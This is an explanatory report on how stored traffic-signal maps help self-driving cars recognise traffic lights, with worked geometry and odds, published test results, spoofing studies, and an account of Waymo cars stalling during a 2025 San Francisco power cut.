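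Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) report in *ArgoTweak* that theirs is the first public collection to combine old maps, current maps and sensor data.

### Changes the check can miss

The check covers only a traffic light's position and rough size, not the rest of its entry. If workers turn a light to face another road, or replace it with one of similar size in the same place, the software will still confirm the old entry. The new light might have an arrow where the old one had a plain disc, and so control a different movement. A detector that recognises arrows, like the one in the Karlsruhe research car, could catch this by comparing the arrows it detects with the map. The signal in Hawaii would probably also pass while switched off, because the lidar measures the housing and not the lamp.

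This weakens Pauls's conjecture about which lanes a signal governs, which the lidar can't check. Pauls suggests that if the signals, markings and stopping line are all unchanged, the links between them should be unchanged too. That holds only if the check can tell an unchanged signal from a similar replacement.

The check only looks for signals already on the map, so it misses new ones, such as the first traffic light at a junction. *aUToLights* starts from the camera's detections instead. It estimates each light's position from its known dimensions and uses the result to correct the map where signals are missing or wrongly included. But software that adds lights in this way relies on the detector to identify signals, so a shop sign that the detector misclassifies on every approach could end up on the map.

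## How the map rules out look-alikes

With a signal map, the software can judge a detection by its position as well as its appearance. If the nearest mapped signal is 2 km away, a yellow disc above the motorway is almost certainly not a traffic light. At a junction the software has to be more exact, so it calculates where each mapped signal should appear in the image. It can then look for signals only in those places, or search the whole image and discard any detection too far from them.

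### Searching only where a signal should appear

The search window is the part of the image where a signal should appear, according to the map. Google's cars used such windows in 2011, and Baidu's Apollo software uses them too. *Fooling Perception via Location* (Tang, Shen and Chen, 2021) describes Apollo's procedure. The software uses the signal's position from the map and the car's position from the localisation system to work out where the signal should appear. It draws a box there, enlarges it to allow for errors, and crops the image to that box. The detector runs only on the cropped image. If it finds several traffic lights, the software keeps the one closest to the predicted position.

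A look-alike outside the search window can't cause a false detection, because the detector never processes that part of the image. Searching less of the image also saves time and lets the software work at full resolution. Possatti and colleagues shrank their images to 640 by 480 pixels. They suggest using search windows to avoid this shrinking, which should make distant signals easier to detect.

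The window must be large enough to contain the signal despite errors in the map and the car's position. *Robust Traffic Light and Arrow Detection Using Digital Map* (Yoneda, Kuramoto and colleagues, 2020) uses a square equivalent to 3.6 metres wide at the signal's distance, with one square for each mapped signal that is within 150 metres and faces the car to within 30 degrees. The map has no heights, so the software assumes a flat road and the usual Japanese signal height of 5 metres. If the road ahead starts to climb at 3%, a signal 100 metres away is 3 metres higher than predicted and falls outside the square, unless the software allows for the slope.

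In *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) calculate the size of the search window each time. A fixed window would be larger than necessary when the estimate of the car's position is accurate, and too small when it isn't. They combine the uncertainty of the map with that of the car's position to get a region that should contain the signal with 99.99% probability. If the error in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the region extends about 1.4 metres from the predicted point, and if the standard deviation is 1 metre, it extends about 4.6 metres. The near and far ends of the region also determine the largest and smallest sizes at which the signal can appear, so the software tests only patches within that range.

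A more recent Korean design by Park, Lee and colleagues relies even more on the map. The map and the localisation system supply the signal's position, and the camera identifies only its colour.

### Discarding detections in the wrong place

The research car in Vitória runs its detector on the whole image and applies the map afterwards. Once a relevant signal is within 100 metres, the software places an imaginary sphere, 1.5 metres in radius, around the signal's mapped position and projects both into the image, where the sphere appears as a circle. It discards every detection box whose centre lies outside all the circles, then takes the signal's state from the remaining box closest to a projected position.

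The projection rule gives the size of the circle. At 100 metres its radius is

493 × 1.5 / 100 ≈ 7.4 pixels,

so it covers about 172 of the image's 307,200 pixels.

| Distance to signal | Radius of circle | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 7.4 pixels | 0.06% |
| 50 m | 14.8 pixels | 0.22% |
| 20 m | 37 pixels | 1.4% |

If false detections were spread evenly over the image, a single circle would let through about one in 1,800 at 100 metres and one in 72 at 20 metres. The real filter is less effective because look-alikes such as shop signs and lit windows tend to be at about the same height in the image as signals.

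Brake lamps are easier to exclude. On a level road, anything lower than the camera appears below the horizon at any distance. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, a brake lamp 0.9 metres and the signal 5 metres, the bottom of the circle is 2 metres above the camera, so the brake lamp cannot fall inside it. The exceptions are hills and lamps mounted high on a bus or lorry.

A truck carrying traffic lights would cause no trouble on a motorway, but it might at a junction. If the lights are 3 metres above the road and 15 metres ahead of the car, they appear at the same height in the camera image as a signal 35 metres away.

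### Pairing boxes with mapped signals

Choosing the closest box can go wrong where several signals hang side by side. *aUToLights* instead matches all the boxes and mapped signals together. The software scores each possible pair by how far the box is from the signal's predicted place and how much the two differ in size, with lower scores for closer matches. It rules out pairs that are too far apart or of different types, then picks the set of pairs with the lowest total score.

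Suppose a localisation error shifts the map's predictions 20 pixels to the left, placing signal A at pixel column 100 and signal B at column 130. The detector correctly finds them at columns 120 and 150.

| | Box at 120 (really A) | Box at 150 (really B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for A, at 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Prediction for B, at 130 | 10 | 20 |

If B is the relevant signal and the car picks the box closest to B's predicted position, it will choose the one at 120 and read A's colour. Matching both signals together gives the right answer, because the distances add up to 40 when A is paired with 120 and B with 150, and to 60 the other way round. This works only if the map includes A, so it helps to record signals that the car doesn't have to obey. The detector must also find both signals. If it misses B, the software will pair B with the box at 120, which is only 10 away.

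Because *aUToLights* also looks for signals missing from the map, it keeps detections that match no mapped signal and starts tracking them once they appear in two successive images. The paper justifies this by assuming that false detections are scattered and rarely recur in the same place. That is reasonable for a glint on a window but wrong for a shop sign, which stays in place and can cause the same false detection repeatedly.

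### Why the same score means more near a mapped signal

As the earlier comparison of a street with a motorway showed, the same patch of light is more likely to be a signal where signals are common. In terms of odds,

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal gets such a score than other objects do. The table uses invented odds and a likelihood ratio of 200.

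| Where the patch is | Odds before | Odds after | Probability of a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway with no mapped signals | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| City street, no map | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Image known to contain a signal somewhere | 1 to 50 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Inside a search window | 2 to 1 | 400 to 1 | 99.8% |

The detector performs equally well in every row, so the whole difference comes from the map. Inside the window, even a weak score with a likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% probability, that the detection is a real signal. The car can therefore accept lower scores near a mapped signal, which lets it detect distant signals sooner without accepting many more look-alikes.

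A position filter with a sharp edge rejects every patch outside a circle around the signal's predicted position. Barnes and colleagues instead multiply each patch's score by a weight that falls gradually with distance from that position. If the weight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a patch half a metre away gets a weight of 0.61 and a patch 1.5 metres away gets 0.011. A look-alike at 1.5 metres would then need a score about 55 times as high to beat a real signal at half a metre.

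Yoneda and colleagues also use odds to combine successive images. They work with the logarithm of the odds, so that new evidence can be added instead of multiplied, and keep 80% of the old value each time:

new log-odds = 0.8 × old log-odds + evidence from this image

If every image adds 1 to the total, the probability is 73% after one image and 92% after three, and it levels off at 99.3%. A reflection that appears in only one image soon fades from the total, but a lit sign inside the window adds evidence with every image, just as a signal does.

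The likelihood ratio may be much lower inside the window, which would weaken the odds argument. Objects near a mapped signal include pedestrian lamps and signals for other lanes, which look far more like the relevant signal than a random patch of the street does. If a patch is equally likely to be the signal or a pedestrian lamp before it is scored, and its score is only three times as common for signals as for pedestrian lamps, the probability that it is the signal is 75%.

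### What still gets through

A pedestrian lamp a metre below the signal lies inside the 1.5-metre circle at every distance. It does no harm if the detector also finds the signal, because the signal's box is closer to the predicted position. But if a branch hides the signal, the pedestrian lamp may be the only box left. At some junctions pedestrians get a green light a few seconds before the cars beside them, so the car could mistake their green for its own. The map can't prevent this error, but training the detector to treat pedestrian lamps as background, as in Karlsruhe, makes it less likely.

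A lit object directly behind the signal can also pass, because the circle marks a direction and takes in everything along that line of sight. Suppose a signal stands 4 metres to the right of the camera's path and 3.5 metres above the camera. A shop sign 50 metres beyond it is twice as far to the side and twice as far above the camera. When the car is 50 metres from the signal, the two line up exactly. The sign enters the circle when the car is about 89 metres from the signal and leaves it at about 28 metres. At 50 km/h that takes 4.4 seconds, which includes most of the time when the car should be deciding whether to brake.

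Checking the size of the detected lamp helps a little. Yoneda and colleagues calculate the radius the lamp should have in the image and appear to accept anything from half to two and a half times that. The range has to be wide because a lamp a few pixels across is hard to measure. With their 0.4-metre lamp, the moon, if it was in the window, would pass the size check whenever the signal was between about 22 and 111 metres away. A narrower range would reject more look-alikes but also some distant signals.

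The map also can't correct a misread colour, since it records where a signal stands and not what it is showing. It can help indirectly if it records which arrows the signal has and how they are arranged. At long range a green arrow may blur into a green spot, which the software could mistake for a plain green light. In Japan, arrows usually light up below or beside a signal that is showing red, so the software would be reading a red signal as green. If it knows the layout from the map, it can identify the arrow from the position of the spot.

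### What the tests found

Fairfield and Urmson's test of Google's search windows produced 856 correct detections, 527 misses and three false detections, giving a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 62%. The high precision is weak evidence that the windows rule out look-alikes, because the test included hardly any. The images without a signal were patches taken from beside real traffic lights, where the software would mostly find sky, branches or buildings. A fair test would have included shop signs and brake lamps in the search windows.

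In Vitória, Possatti and colleagues recorded ten drives, made the map from five and tested the system on the other five. Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 moved the first correct reading from about 84 metres before the signal to about 93 metres, on average. The delay between the car coming within 100 metres and that reading fell from 1.53 to 0.65 seconds. The lower threshold let in more false boxes, but the map removed them "most of the time". They don't say how many, and they didn't measure the map's benefit directly by running the system without it.

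At the lower threshold, the system also reported green in 13 of roughly 4,100 images in which the relevant signal was red. At the camera's 16 images a second, that adds up to less than a second, and Possatti and colleagues say the errors were brief and happened far from the signal. The system also reported green in 146 of about 4,700 images labelled as having no signal in range, nearly all of them on one long drive. The researchers don't explain these, but the software may have counted a signal as in range when the labels did not, which would be harmless. The system reported red for a green signal in one image and failed to recognise a green signal in about 160 others.

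Barnes and colleagues drove more than 30 km around Oxford, past 102 traffic lights, and compared searching the whole image with searches guided by the map. They set each version's threshold so that it found 99% of the signals, then measured its precision. The map improved precision by up to 40%. Weighting patches by their distance from the predicted place accounted for up to 15%, and helped most when the car's position was uncertain, because the larger search window could then hold more look-alikes. With the map, processing an image took 0.53 seconds instead of 5.23.

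Telling the software how many signals to expect in the image, but not their positions, improved precision by more than 20% when colour reading was included. This matches the third row of the odds table, where knowing that a signal is somewhere in view helps a great deal. But the classifier in these tests used hand-designed features and was much weaker than current detectors, which make fewer mistakes for the map to remove, so the gain today could be smaller. The tests also took place in daylight, so they don't measure how much the map helps at night, when lit signs are most conspicuous.

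Yoneda and colleagues report F-values for recognition with and without "spatial prior" information. An F-value is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.

| | Precision | Recall | F-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, with prior | 93.8% | 89.9% | 0.918 |
| Traffic lights, without prior | 93.7% | 89.4% | 0.915 |
| Arrows, with prior | 77.1% | 51.7% | 0.567 |
| Arrows, without prior | 54.2% | 38.6% | 0.429 |

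Each figure is an average over bands of distance, so the F-values for arrows don't follow exactly from the other two columns.

The version "without prior" apparently still used the map to place its search windows. It left out only the extra weighting by position and the information about how the arrows were arranged. The almost equal results for ordinary traffic lights therefore show that the weighting adds little once the window is small, which agrees with Barnes and colleagues. The results for arrows show that knowing the arrangement helps a lot. The table doesn't show how well the software would work with no map.

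Yoneda and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, the detector used in Vitória. It had higher precision (97.2%) but found only 59.8% of the traffic lights, missing many distant ones and most of those in dark scenes. All its training images were taken in daytime, so its low detection rate is better evidence about the training than about maps.

*aUToLights* measures the effects of the map and of tracking separately. Adding the map to the detector cut the average error in a light's position from 1.19 to 0.39 metres. The share of lights whose type and state the software classified correctly stayed at 92.8%, and rose to 96.0% only when the software also tracked the lights over time. This fits the idea that a map contains a signal's position but not what it is showing. The test images came from a closed track and a test site, which probably had few of the look-alikes found on a shopping street.

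These studies are several years old, and newer comparisons are hard to find. A September 2026 overview by Zou and colleagues cites work from 2017 and 2019 as examples of map-assisted recognition. No recent study appears to have run the same modern detector with and without a map on images chosen because they contain look-alikes. The published figures can't replace such a test, because the systems used different cameras, roads and scoring rules. The case for position filters therefore rests mainly on geometry, with support from the Oxford work.

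### When the car is wrong about its own position

The predicted place of a signal is only as accurate as the car's estimate of its own position and heading. The effect of an error in that estimate depends on the error's direction. The table uses the Vitória camera and a signal 4 metres to the right of the car's path and 3.5 metres above the camera.

| Error | Shift at 20 m | Shift at 50 m | Shift at 100 m |
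|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m sideways | 12.3 pixels | 4.9 pixels | 2.5 pixels |
| 0.5 m forwards | 3.4 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 0.1 pixels |
| 1° in heading | 8.6 pixels | 8.6 pixels | 8.6 pixels |
| Radius of the circle, for comparison | 37 pixels | 14.8 pixels | 7.4 pixels |

An error in the car's estimated position along the road hardly matters at long range, because the signal is almost straight ahead either way. A sideways error shifts the signal's expected position in the image more, but the shift and the circle shrink with distance at the same rate, so a tolerance of 1.5 metres covers a half-metre error at any distance. The Vitória car's localisation was accurate to within 0.28 metres along the road and 0.14 metres across it, well inside the tolerance.

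Heading errors are the main difficulty at long range. At 100 metres, a one-degree error shifts the predicted position 1.7 metres sideways, so the filter would reject the real signal until the car was about 86 metres from it. If the car's nose dips by one degree under braking and the software doesn't correct for it, the predicted position shifts just as far vertically.

*D2HDMap* (2026), a study of lane maps, simulates real operation with a localisation error of 0.5 metres and 2.5 degrees. If both errors shifted the prediction the same way, the Vitória filter would reject the correct signal until the car was about 23 metres away. Stopping from 50 km/h in that distance requires braking at 4.2 m/s², more than four times as hard as the gentle stop described earlier. A car with good lidar localisation may rarely be that far off, but this example shows how quickly a small error in angle uses up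 the filter's tolerance.

Barnes and colleagues found that reducing the position error below about 0.6 metres made little difference to precision. That suggests a car doesn't need the most expensive positioning equipment to benefit from a signal map. But they simulated extra errors only in position, so their result doesn't show how accurately the car has to know its heading.

A larger window would help, but it also lets in more look-alikes, because doubling its width and height quadruples its area. *TLD-READY* criticises the method for this, arguing that imperfect calibration, localisation and maps make the projection unreliable and force developers to use large windows.

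An error can also make the car obey the wrong signal. Suppose the signals for going straight on and turning left hang 3 metres apart. If the predicted position of the straight-on signal is off by more than 1.5 metres towards the left-turn signal, it will be closer to the left-turn signal than to the straight-on one. Both signals are real, so a better detector would not help. Joint pairing might, because it would show that all the predictions had shifted the same way.

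### Deliberate interference

An attacker could cause such an error deliberately. In a simulation, Tang and colleagues fed Apollo false satellite positions, which moved its search window. In one scenario, the window moved from a red signal to a green one at the next junction, and the simulated car drove through the red light. In another, the window no longer contained any signal, and the car stopped although its signal was green. The simulation covered only one road, and the car had no other source for its position.

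In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) interfered with the lidar on real vehicles and shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres with each of three common localisation programs. That is more than the width of a typical lane and nearly three times the tolerance in Vitória. The programs relied on lidar alone, so a car that also uses satellite positioning and motion sensors should be harder to mislead. The researchers did not test traffic light recognition, but a shift that large would move any search window based on the same position estimate.

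A position filter therefore makes the camera's reading depend on the localisation system. Detecting signals where the map has none might reveal a localisation error, but the car can't get that evidence if it searches only the parts of the image where the map predicts signals.

### Checking a stop sign against the map

The same kind of check works for signs. *Stop sign detection and response*, a Google patent by Silver, Ferguson and colleagues (2016), describes software that first checks whether the map has a stop sign where the car detected one. It then checks whether the detected sign has the size and angle that the mapped sign should have from the car's position. If both checks pass, the car uses the map to decide whether the sign applies to its lane.

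If the car detects a stop sign that isn't on the map, it checks the sign's height, size and orientation, its distance from the lane, and whether a person, school bus or traffic cone is nearby. A small sign held up beside a person in the lane is probably a crossing guard's and applies to the car. If the sign is upside down, the guard is probably just carrying it. These checks could catch the hand-held sign that the BMW missed, which a strict position filter would discard.

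The billboard that stopped a Model 3 would fail the first check, because no map should list a stop sign there. The other cues might not rule it out as easily. The patent treats a sign that is large, high up and within a few metres of the lane as probably permanent, and a picture on a billboard can be both large and high. The car would have to reject it for being too far from the road or part of a larger board. Silver and colleagues give no test results, and a patent doesn't show that Google's cars ever worked this way.

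In the patent, the car can also respond to a mapped stop sign that it hasn't detected, for example because a parked van is in the way. The sign's message never changes, so the map contains everything the car needs to know. With a traffic signal, the car can learn from the map only that the signal is there, and it still has to detect which light is on.

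## Does a car with a signal map fail safely?

In 2011 Fairfield and Urmson, the Google engineers whose mapping method is described above, argued that a car with a signal map will mostly fail safely. Because the map shows where signals should be, the car can assume that a signal it fails to detect is yellow, and slow down. It would run a red light only if it missed every red lamp facing it and also detected a green one that wasn't there. That is unlikely at a junction where several lights show the same state, and most false detections near a signal do no harm. The argument assumes that slowing or stopping is safe.

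In 2011, Google's cars had a person at the wheel who could deal with a needless stop. A driverless car has no such person, so the argument that it fails safely depends more on each premise being true.

### An unseen signal counts as yellow

Treating a signal as yellow doesn't always mean stopping for it. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* describes the choice on yellow as a comparison of two distances: the shortest in which the car can stop, and the longest from which it can still cross before the yellow ends. If we ignore the width of the junction, they are roughly

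stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

crossing distance = v × y

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before it brakes, a the braking rate and y the yellow time left. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 39 metres to stop. With three seconds of yellow left, it can cross from up to 42 metres away. Wherever it is, at least one of the two choices is safe.

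A car that assumes a hidden light is yellow can't know how much of the yellow is left. The light may already have been red for half a minute, so y is zero and stopping is the only safe choice.

In practice this causes less trouble than it might. A car that has never seen the signal starts slowing from far away and can stop at the line. If a lorry hides a green light when the car is 39 metres from the line, the car reaches the line in 2.8 seconds, before a three-second yellow could have run out. The danger arises when the car can't brake well, for example on an icy road that limits braking to 2 m/s², where it needs 55 metres to stop. If it loses sight of the green between 42 and 55 metres from the line, it can neither stop in time nor be sure of crossing before red.

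Google's own design raises a more serious objection. The engineers tagged some lights on the map as "dim", and the software assumed that those were green, so the car's default at these lights is to go. They presumably did this because a car that missed a faint green lamp on most approaches would keep braking for nothing. Suppose the car misses a dim light in 80% of images when the light is green and in 5% when it is red, and that the light shows each colour half the time. There is then a 94% chance that a light the car misses is green. If entering on red is 1,000 times as bad as stopping on green, the car should go only when that chance is at least 99.9%.

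Google's engineers could reply that a dim light is rarely the only one at a junction, and that a red lamp on any of the others would still stop the car. The exception then depends on those other lights.

### Going wrongly takes two mistakes

Suppose three red lights face the car's lane. The software needs to detect only one of them to hold the car at the line. If it also mistakes a green shop sign inside a search window for a green light, the car still waits, as long as the software lets any detected red override green. If the software misses all three reds and detects no false green, the car treats the signal as yellow.

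This reasoning holds only if the map lists the right lights. If a mapmaker links the left-turn signals to the lane that goes straight on, the car can correctly read those signals as green and enter the junction while its real signal is red. Because the car makes no perception error, the yellow default is not triggered.

The default also does nothing at a junction that got its first signals after the survey. The car expects no signal there, so it has no reason to slow when it sees none. It could search the whole image and slow for any convincing signal that isn't on the map, but it would then slow for convincing look-alikes too.

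Map checks of the kind Pauls tested reduce this risk, but its size is unclear without a known error rate for signal maps. A calculation that multiplies small probabilities to show that a car will almost never run a red light needs to add the chance of a wrong map as a separate term, which may well be the largest.

### Several lights rarely fail together

In Google's test of its search windows, the software missed 38% of the lights. But a junction usually has more than one light, and if the misses are independent, the chance of missing all of them is 5.5% with three lights (0.38³) and 2.1% with four (0.38⁴).

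They aren't independent, though. Low sun can wash out every lamp at once, and a lorry can hide the whole group. An error in the car's estimate of its own heading shifts every search window the same way. Let c be the chance that some common cause hides all the lights, m the chance of missing each light otherwise, and n the number of lights. Then

chance of missing all = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

Suppose c is 5%. To keep the overall miss rate at 38%, m has to be 34.7%.

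| Lights facing the car | All missed, independent | All missed, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 5.0% |

With a common cause, extra lights soon stop helping. No number of them brings the chance below 5%.

Distance has a similar effect, because all the lights at a junction look small at the same time. Suppose half the images come from far away, where the software misses 66% of lights, and half from close up, where it misses 10%. The average is still 38%, but the chance of missing all three lights is 29% far away and 0.1% close up, or 14% overall. The 5.5% figure, which assumes that misses are independent, is therefore too low as an average and much too high for the last part of the approach, which matters most. Google's premise may be stronger than its arithmetic implies, if nothing blocks the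 view.

A gap in the map matters even where a junction has other signals. If the map omits one of three lights, the chance that the car misses all the listed ones rises from 5.5% to 14.4%, assuming the misses are independent.

Most common causes of a missed light hide it without showing the car a green one. When glare or a lorry hides the lights, the car has nothing to read, so it slows, as the engineers intended. A displaced search window is worse because it can both hide the red light and put another junction's green light in its place, as in Tang and colleagues' simulation. The two mistakes there had the same cause, so multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong probability of both happening together.

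### False detections near a signal do no harm

The engineers give the brake lights of a vehicle ahead as an example of a harmless false detection. If the software mistakes them for a red signal, the car slows, which it probably has to do anyway because the vehicle in front is braking.

That works because brake lamps are red. A green pedestrian lamp or the next junction's green light gives the car a reason to go, and then only a detected red lamp would stop it. The premise also leaves out errors in which the detector finds the right signal in the right place but gets its colour wrong. A detector that reads a red light as green both misses the red and reports a false green, so one mistake is enough where the argument assumes two are needed.

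Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Fool the Stoplight*. They interfered with the appearance of real traffic lights and studied how the Karlsruhe research car responded on closed ground while driving itself with its map and full recognition software. They focused on misread colours because a stored map should defeat the obvious alternatives, hiding a signal or inventing one. The map shows where a hidden signal ought to be and makes an invented one implausible.

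The tests largely support this. The software filtered out invented signals and always marked a vanished signal "unknown", which this car's planner treats as red. Where several lights governed the car's lane, interfering with one had no effect, because a correct reading of another overrode it. At a junction with a single light, however, the car sometimes read red as green and drove on. In other runs it recovered the correct colour late and braked hard, or stopped beyond the line. The effect was inconsistent and depended on the surroundings. Pavlitska and colleagues found the complete system much harder to mislead than a detector on its own.

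These were deliberate attacks by people who knew the car's software from the inside, so they don't show how often a car misreads a light by accident. A rough idea comes from Vitória, where the system reported green in 13 of about 4,100 images of a red light, or 0.32%. If r is the chance of misreading a light and m the chance of missing it, a false green at a junction with n independent lights has a probability of

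(m + r)ⁿ − mⁿ

because the software must miss or misread every light, and misread at least one. With r at 0.32%, a junction with one light produces a false green in 0.32% of images. With three lights and Google's 38% miss rate, the figure is 0.14%, and if the car misses only 10% of lights it is 0.01%. The numbers come from different systems and describe single images, so they are only a guide. They do show that a missed light has a cost even when the car reads another one, since each missed red is one fewer that could overrule a false green.

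### A car that stops is safe

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes social media videos of several driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Under the yellow default, a car slows and stops at a dark signal, as it should, but no green light will come on to release it. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars therefore treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that they could go, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

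A car that finds no lit lamp has good reason to ask whether the signal has lost power, because the camera may instead have missed a working red light. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that a car waiting at a working signal fails to find a lit lamp one time in 1,000. When the car finds none, the chance that the signal is really dark is only about 9%, so a car that went ahead would usually be passing a working signal without knowing its colour. In a district where half the signals have lost power, that chance rises to 99.9%. One of the remedies Waymo announced, giving its cars information about regional power cuts, should therefore help.

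Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator on 30 January 2026. Signals began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to remote staff began to far exceed their usual volume. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which is at least two minutes during which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the number caused by dark signals.

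The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 retrievals in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it must have misread the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

San Francisco's records show how those stops affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers, counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way when firefighters reached the substation where the power cut had begun, and a third blocked a unit on its way to a burning building. Cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42 reports, and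 one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move, while SFMTA documents at least four such incidents. At a conference with the regulator in January, a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records contain three, which fits that description, but one involved the ambulance. SFMTA concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and thinks its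 count is too low because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

None of these accounts mentions a Waymo car hitting anyone at a dark junction, so the cautious default seems to have worked, at least in avoiding collisions. A car without a map might have done worse after sunset, when an unlit housing is hard to see and the software may not detect that the junction has signals. Waymo doesn't explain what part its maps played.

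Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops, for how long and how many other cars do the same. The earlier comparison counted a needless stop as a small chance of a rear-end crash, but left out the possibility of holding up an ambulance behind the car. A stop that would do little harm on an ordinary afternoon can do serious harm in a power cut, which is also when cars stop most often.

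Officials haven't settled whether the stops were acceptable. San Diego's transit operator cited the power cut when it objected to Waymo's expansion. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved its updated passenger safety plan on 14 August. Their *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the cars' ability to operate safely on public roads is a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

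### When an officer replaces the signal

During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, a problem that the yellow default doesn't solve. The same problem led to one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and that cars had failed to stay stopped when police told them to. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the software update by 6 November.

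When a lorry hides a mapped signal, the map still shows that the signal is there, so the car can proceed cautiously. Maps don't include police officers directing traffic. To provide the same protection when an officer is hidden from view, the software has to keep a record that someone was directing traffic a moment ago and treat the last instruction as still in force.

### What backups can add

A runtime monitor is separate software that checks a car's decisions against fixed rules as it drives. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* describes a monitor whose rules are traffic laws written as logical formulas, such as one against passing the stopping line on red. In simulation, the monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, during which a car at 13 m/s travels less than a metre. The simulated car broke no traffic-light rules at 30,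 50 or 70 km/h.

Such a monitor can catch a planner that receives "red" and drives on. If the monitor and the planner get the signal state from the same detector, the monitor can't catch a false green, because going on green is legal. The monitor also had trouble telling the relevant signal from its neighbours at less than 25 metres. At 50 km/h, a car 25 metres away has to brake at almost 4 m/s² to stop at the line.

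A second camera with its own detector, as in the Karlsruhe car, gives a more independent check. Dirt on one lens won't affect the other camera, but low sun may blind both because they face the same way. If a second camera halves the probability of the common cause in the earlier table, the chance of missing every light cannot fall below 2.5%.

When the camera finds no lit lamp on a signal, lidar can help by showing whether anything is blocking the view. If laser pulses reach the housing, a power failure becomes more likely. A radio broadcast of the signal's state would still reach the car when glare or a lorry hides the lamps, but a signal that has lost power will probably stop broadcasting too unless its transmitter has a battery.

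Remote staff handle rare, unrelated problems well, because they can look at the whole scene, recognise a dead signal and release the car in seconds. They can be overwhelmed when many cars need help for the same reason, as happened in San Francisco. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 30 requests a minute. At 25 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. If requests rise by 60%, to 40 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the newest will wait nearly seven minutes, long enough to block a street. This fits Waymo's timeline, in which a sudden backlog followed hours of normal service.

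Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo now has a fleet-wide alert for sudden rises in cars' requests to remote staff about dead signals. It can also mark a whole region as having lost power, so that its cars there send fewer requests. The mark makes a car more likely to treat an unlit signal as dead, so Waymo has to remove it promptly when the power returns. SFCTA reports that at the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't judge how large a disruption the staff could now handle.

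The yellow default holds up best against these objections, provided the exception for dim lights is removed. The claim that a failure takes two mistakes holds where the map is right and several lights face the car, but at a junction with only one light, a single misread lamp can be enough. The assumption that mistakes are independent is a best case, and false detections are harmless only when they are red. The assumption that stopping is safe fails when all the cars in a fleet stop for the same reason. The 2011 argument still supports the useful conclusion that a car with a correct map is unlikely to run a red light merely because it didn't detect the light.

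## Recognising signals without a map of them

A signal map protects a car only on streets that have been surveyed and have not changed since. Elsewhere, the car has to find signals by sight, as a person does in an unfamiliar city. Some developers think cars should do this everywhere.

### The case for driving by sight

Lidar News' *Tesla's Vision-Based Approach to Autonomous Driving* reports that in 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, called it "unscalable" to collect, build and maintain high-definition lidar maps, and expected that keeping them up to date would be extremely difficult. A car that relies on these maps needs a survey before its first trip in a new city and another whenever a junction changes. Software that works by sight can in principle go wherever there are roads, and an improvement to it helps on every street. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* still describes AI for vision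 and planning as "the only way to achieve a general solution" for self-driving.

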